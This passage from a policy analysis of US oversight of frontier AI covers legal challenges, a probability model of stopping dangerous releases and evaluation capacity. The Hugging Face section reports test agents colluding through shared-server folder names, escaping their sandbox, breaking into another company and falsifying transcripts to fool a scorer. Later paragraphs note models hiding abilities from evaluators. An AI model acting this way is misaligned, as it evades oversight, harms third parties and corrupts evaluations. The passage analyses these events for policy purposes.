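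To distinguish persuasion from coercion, lower courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned any bad consequences. Commerce plainly had power over OpenAI, and the consequences were clear without anyone mentioning them. The tone of the conversations is unknown, though Altman has described them as a "collaborative back and forth", so a court would have to hear from the people who took part.

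These cases protect speech, so a developer relying on them would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech. Even then, the government could reply that it was trying to prevent cyberattacks, not to suppress an opinion. That reply would fail if, for example, officials had asked for changes to a model's answers about politics, but secrecy makes such requests harder to detect.

Administrative law may give developers a better way to challenge such a scheme. In the 1990s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration told employers at thousands of dangerous workplaces that they could avoid most inspections by joining a "voluntary" safety programme, which demanded more than the law required. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), the D.C. Circuit struck the programme down because the agency had not asked for public comments first. Employers could refuse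 to join, but the court called the programme's voluntary form "a veil for the threat it obscures". A developer could make the same argument against a testing framework that protects those who join from export controls.

It would still need to prove the link, using a document it wasn't allowed to copy. The requirement to ask for public comments also has an exception for military and foreign affairs, and export decisions are largely exempt from ordinary review. The customer's lawsuit against the June letter could have tested some of this, but courts often dismiss a case once the government has withdrawn the restriction.

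The biggest obstacle is that the companies with the best evidence have the least reason to sue. Customers have more reason to, but they must show that the government caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by social media users who couldn't show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused the removal of their posts. A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 could have shown this link more easily, because OpenAI publicly gave the government's request as the reason. But the preview lasted only 13 days, and few lawsuits make much progress in that time.

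### What the secret scheme lacks

An open licensing system would give developers several things that these arrangements don't, starting with a published standard. Even the vague "public interest" test in telecoms comes with decades of decisions that show how the FCC applies it. One participant, speaking to Axios, described the framework's definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

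Mayer Brown points out that BIS could have used a public route, the temporary category on the export control list for technologies it has just decided to control. An entry there would have given every developer the same technical threshold, whereas Lutnick's letter went to one company and covered two products.

A developer also needs to know the reasons for a decision, so that it can fix the problem or contest the finding. China Telecom Americas could answer the government's concerns in writing before losing its licence, and the FCC published an order explaining its decision. Anthropic got only verbal evidence against Fable and had to infer which report the Fable order was based on. The framework has no known procedure for challenging a finding that a model is covered, or an official's objection to a trusted partner.

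The informal approach was faster than any formal hearing would have been. China Telecom's case took about 21 months, while Anthropic had its models back in 18 days and OpenAI waited less than two weeks. But those short waits reflected the priorities of senior officials dealing with two of the industry's best-known companies. A small developer without access to the Commerce Secretary could not expect the same treatment and would have no deadline to cite.

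Smaller companies had already complained by early August, according to Fortune (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft and knew roughly what officials wanted. A start-up whose next model proved unexpectedly good at hacking might not learn that the framework covered it until an official called. It was also unclear whether any allied governments could count as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

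Replacing the framework with a licence would not solve all of these problems. BIS already runs a formal licensing system, but it keeps individual applications confidential, and Congress has exempted its decisions from most court review. A developer refused an export licence would know who had refused it, but might learn little more about the reasons than under the framework and have little more chance of overturning the decision.

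### What officials have good reason to hide

Some of the secrecy is justified. A developer that knew the exact questions in the cyber benchmark could train its model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services could use the same questions to learn which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous. Officials also need to protect details of unpatched software flaws, working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, and the trade secrets of the companies they test.

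The government could still publish its procedure, including who makes each decision, how a developer submits a model, how long officials have to respond, what happens if they miss the deadline, and where a developer can appeal. It could describe the kinds of ability that bring a model under the scheme without releasing the test questions. After each review, it could announce that the review had taken place, how long it took and whether the developer had changed anything, as the FDA does in outline when it closes a consultation on a new crop.

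Reasons are harder to publish when the evidence is classified, but other agencies do it. The security officials who advise the FCC use secret intelligence, and the commission still publishes orders based on unclassified facts. In the China Telecom case, the court found those facts sufficient. Officials dealing with an AI developer could likewise publish a summary and give the full evidence to company lawyers with security clearance. They could also have put their evidence against Fable in a confidential annex to the June letter, instead of giving it only orally. The annex would have revealed the technique only to the company that had to fix the problem.

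## What each instrument can do about catastrophic risk

A scheme can be open and fair to developers and still miss a model that helps someone start a pandemic. The government can stop a dangerous release only if the scheme covers the model, officials get information in time, their assessment detects the danger, and the government has the power to act and uses it.

### Multiplying four probabilities

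The chance of stopping a dangerous release is the product of the chances of those four steps:

**Chance of stopping = coverage × timely information × detection × action**

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Detection, for example, is the chance that officials spot the danger in a model that the scheme covers and they have had time to examine. Coverage means the share of dangerous releases that the scheme covers, which may be much lower than the share of all releases. If nearly every developer joins a voluntary scheme but the most reckless one stays out, coverage could still be poor.

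The numbers in the table are invented. They are for a hosted model from an American developer, under a reasonably well-run version of each instrument. "Action" includes persuading the developer to fix the model or hold it back.

| Instrument | Coverage | Timely information | Detection | Action | Chance of stopping | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 90% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.5% | Action |
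| Voluntary testing | 70% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 11% | Action |
| Consultation | 70% | 80% | 25% | 40% | 6% | Detection |
| Review | 90% | 95% | 50% | 70% | 30% | Detection |
| Preclearance | 90% | 95% | 60% | 90% | 46% | Detection |
| Licensing | 90% | 95% | 70% | 90% | 54% | Detection |

Notification does badly because several of its steps are weak. Even if the government could always act on a notice, the chance would rise only to about 5 per cent, since most notices would arrive late or reveal little. In a consultation, officials mostly read what the developer has written, so they detect less than a tester would. Voluntary testers may find as much as reviewers do but can't object to a release. Preclearance gives officials more time than review, and licensing lets them act on dangers they discover later. (The licensing figure therefore includes some releases that go ahead but that officials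 suspend before a catastrophe.)

For the three strongest instruments, detection is the weakest step, so better tests would help more than extra legal power. If better tests raised the detection rate under review from 50 to 80 per cent, review would stop 48 per cent of dangerous releases, slightly more than preclearance would with the tests assumed in the table.

An approval agency could avoid the problem by refusing every model that its tests can't show to be safe, as the 1962 law requires for drugs. It would then stop many dangerous models without detecting what was wrong with them. If that raised the detection figure to 95 per cent, preclearance would stop 73 per cent of dangerous releases. This rule would also keep many harmless models off the market.

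### What stopping a release is worth

Suppose one release in 1,000 would cause $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is then $1 billion per release, and a rule that stops half of the dangerous releases would prevent $500 million of that.

The rule also has costs. Suppose it delays each release by a month, which costs customers and the developer $100 million, and officials wrongly refuse 4 per cent of releases, at a cost of $5 billion each. Wrongful refusals then cost an average of $200 million per release, bringing the total cost to $300 million and leaving a net benefit of $200 million. These figures are invented too, and changing any one of them can make the rule's costs exceed its benefits.

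| Assumption changed | Saving per release | Cost per release | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| One release in 10,000 is dangerous | $50 million | $300 million | −$250 million |
| A dangerous release does $10 trillion of harm | $5 billion | $300 million | $4.7 billion |
| The rule stops 20% of dangerous releases | $200 million | $300 million | −$100 million |
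| The delay lasts six months | $500 million | $800 million | −$300 million |
| Officials wrongly refuse 20% of releases | $500 million | $1.1 billion | −$600 million |

With the other assumptions unchanged, the rule's benefits equal its costs if it stops 30 per cent of dangerous releases, or if about one release in 1,700 is dangerous.

Comparing each instrument with the next lightest is more useful than comparing it with no oversight. When expected harm is $1 billion per release, each percentage point in the first table is worth $10 million. Moving from review to preclearance adds about 16 points, or $160 million, so it makes sense only if the longer delays and extra refusals cost less than that. Voluntary testing is worth only about $110 million per release, but it may cost little enough to be worthwhile.

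The largest disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. If developers made 200 frontier releases in that time and a 10 per cent risk came entirely from them, each release would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing extinction. That is a lower chance than in the example above, but the harm would be thousands of times greater. Even if each life is valued at only $1 million, a rule that halved this risk would be worth $2 trillion per release, far more than any plausible cost of delay. Franzen himself worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another, and for someone who shares that view, the costs in the table still matter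 a great deal.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The risk Hubinger describes might not come from releases. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off, to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent, a copy of a model working through a task with software tools, was supposed to stay in an environment sealed off from the internet and the other agents.

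Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw that the agent was supposed to use. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave each other messages in folder names on a shared server that supplied their software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they escaped to the internet on 8 July through a flaw in the same server. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into parts of its production systems by using login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online, along with other weaknesses.

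OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, warned Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

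The break-in was far from a catastrophe. But an instrument that applies only when a developer releases a model would not have covered OpenAI's internal prototype, so it could not have reduced the risk from it, however good the other three steps were. The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been through about a month of government testing and went on general release on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Testing how a model behaves for customers doesn't show whether the developer can contain it in its own laboratory.

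In September, the organisations that wrote to Senate leaders through ARI asked for models to be examined before internal as well as external deployment. That would close part of the gap, but OpenAI's agents escaped during such an examination, so a rule that only required more testing would have required more of the activity that went wrong. Requiring a licence to run powerful models with their safeguards off would address the danger more directly. The licence could require developers to separate agents from one another and prevent them from accessing working credentials, and inspectors could check both.

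A well-targeted notification duty might also have helped, even though notification comes last in the table. Agents had already reached the internet through the same server on 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using the server to pass messages, but staff decided not to stop the test. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. Staff took it offline, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July.

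If the law had required OpenAI to report containment failures within 72 hours, officials could have known about the June alert by 30 June, eight days before the escape that led to Hugging Face. They would still have needed the power to pause the tests and someone who understood the report. Few governments are ready to receive such warnings. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

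### How reliable are dangerous-capability tests?

Tests are much better at proving that a model is dangerous than at proving that it is safe. If evaluators get a model to explain how to make a weapon, they know it can, but if they fail, the model may lack the knowledge or they may not have found the right way to ask.

Britain's AI Security Institute is good at getting AI models to produce dangerous information. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes its staff sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest model at the time.

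The value of a test also depends on who runs it. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems that the companies left out. But if one government team can find much more than another in the same model, a clean result from a single team is weak evidence of safety.

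Scores can also mislead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. For example, an agent could fail one of the impossible tasks in ExploitGym and still be good at hacking.

Evaluators can't always trust those records either. The agents at OpenAI wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked out how to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found such falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Because it had more than a thousand very long transcripts, METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

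Some models also recognise when they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report* warned, and the British institute is studying whether this changes their behaviour. If one dangerous model in four could hide its abilities well enough to pass, detection under preclearance would fall from 60 to 45 per cent, and the chance of stopping a dangerous release would fall from 46 to 35 per cent. Legal powers can't make up for that, because officials would have no reason to use them against a model that had passed.

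Even a model that doesn't deceive its evaluators can behave differently outside the laboratory. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It was much simpler than a frontier model, which has far more uses for evaluators to anticipate.

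The companies also control much of the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by developers or by assessors they choose. That is an overstatement, given the British institute's testing, but British and American testers still need the developer's agreement to examine a closed model before its release.

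Nobody knows what share of catastrophically dangerous models the tests would catch. To measure this, researchers would have to run the tests on a set of models already known to be that dangerous. They can do something similar on a small scale by training harmless abilities into a model, teaching it to hide them, and asking evaluators to find them. But a model that learned to hide an ability on its own might hide it differently.

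### A few dozen evaluators

CAISI, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A temporary loan brings CAISI's total this year to about $15 million. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer puts its workforce at over three times CAISI's, which suggests that CAISI has around 30 people.

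The money would pay for a similar number of staff. The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million would cover 28 of them and leave nothing for computing. Before the June order, developers had released six frontier models within three months. If CAISI had spent 30 days reviewing each, it would have had two reviews under way at any time. That would have put about 15 people on each review and left nobody to design new tests, examine Chinese models or advise other agencies.

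The think tank estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's 2025 AI plan, and that a minimal version would cost $26 million. In the invented example above, expected harm was $1 billion per release. If an extra $70 million a year improved detection enough to stop one more dangerous release in a hundred, it would save $10 million per release and pay for itself after seven releases, and very few of the legal changes under discussion would cost so little.

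Money alone won't solve the problem. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the British institute earn at most £145,000, yet many have turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Testers also need someone to act on their findings. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that CAISI made the risk assessments behind the June restrictions on Anthropic, but Transformer reports that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. If so, the officials with the power to act didn't rely on the people best able to detect the danger.

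In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer ties to the White House might make the government more likely to act on a bad test result. Critics fear that they will also make staff less willing to report one, especially now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader.

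### Open weights and foreign developers

With open weights, oversight depends on what officials do before release, because suspending a licence doesn't recall the copies. In the table of invented figures, licensing therefore loses its advantage over preclearance, and its chance of stopping a catastrophe falls from 54 to 46 per cent. Officials must also test what the model could do after other people modify it, because removing its safeguards often takes very little computing power, according to Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

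Foreign developers mainly reduce coverage. NIST reports that CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI can use such an assessment to warn American companies and hospitals, but it can't block the model's release. If a third of dangerous releases came from developers beyond the government's reach, coverage under preclearance would fall from 90 to 60 per cent, and the chance of stopping a dangerous release would fall from 46 to 31 per cent.

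Blocking an American model may also only delay the harm. Suppose another developer publishes a comparable model six months later, and half the harm that the rule seemed to prevent happens anyway. The rule's savings then fall from $500 million to $250 million per release, less than its $300 million cost. In that case, the rule is worth having only if people use the six months to prepare.

### Models that change during a review

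Officials may also finish assessing a model after its developer has replaced it. Ball wrote in 2025 that developers were updating their models' weights almost every week. At that rate, a developer would make about a dozen updates during a 90-day review. The agency would approve an out-of-date model if it ignored these updates, but it would never finish the review if it started over after each one.

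Thresholds can fall behind in the same way. Ball points out that many rules based on a model's training missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. He concludes that the law should oversee companies and their safety practices. He proposes letting developers opt in to supervision by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from some lawsuits over misuse by their customers.

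Overseeing the whole company, for example by licensing it, suits models that are updated constantly and can also cover models used only internally. But a company with excellent procedures can still build a model whose abilities surprise it, so a regulator would also need to test individual models, at least when their abilities jumped. Evaluators working inside the company, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes, could test versions during training and so face fewer surprises when it ends. But 30 evaluators spread over six developers would mean only five at each.

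### The case for resilience

If no release control will stop every model, governments can also try to reduce the harm from those that get through. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already criticised the focus on controlling what models can do and who can use them.

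Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument most fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that a policy of keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint, which one breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could destroy. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep the policy working, governments would have to license releases, restrict open weights and perhaps control access to hosted models. Each new technology would lead to demands for similar controls.

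Resilience policies place defences at many points in society. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Against cyberattacks, they can pay people to report software flaws and help hospitals, schools and power companies test their own systems. These measures work whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all.

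The history of computer security partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. For years, automated tools that were free to download have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and defenders have put them to good use. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that teenagers could take down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that government action might have reduced the damage. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. They say resilience would be far less burdensome than strict controls but don't estimate the burden of either.

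In the invented example, suppose better defences cut the harm from every dangerous release by a fifth. That would save $200 million per release without any rule on releases. It would also reduce the rule's savings from $500 million to $400 million, because the releases the rule stopped would have done less harm. If defences halved the harm, the rule would save $250 million, which is less than it would cost. How strict the rule should be therefore depends partly on how good the defences are, and many of them are currently poor.

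The strongest reply is that some harms allow no recovery. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about advanced AI. The institute expects that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, which would leave no one to learn from the mistake or repair the damage. A severe pandemic would leave survivors, but better hospitals would do little for the millions who died before a vaccine was ready.

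This reply only counts against resilience measures that help society recover. Other resilience measures, such as screening DNA orders, can prevent an attack, as a ban on releasing the model might. The reply also doesn't directly support controls on release. If a superintelligent system could escape its developer, the dangerous moment might come during training or internal use, as it did on a small scale at OpenAI. Someone who accepts the institute's argument should therefore want the government to control what developers build and run, because a check at release would come too late.

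For misuse, the two approaches work best together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic announced an early version of Mythos but kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities. The delay gave defenders a chance to use the model first. But weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects America's critical infrastructure, still had no access to it, according to the Institute for Progress.
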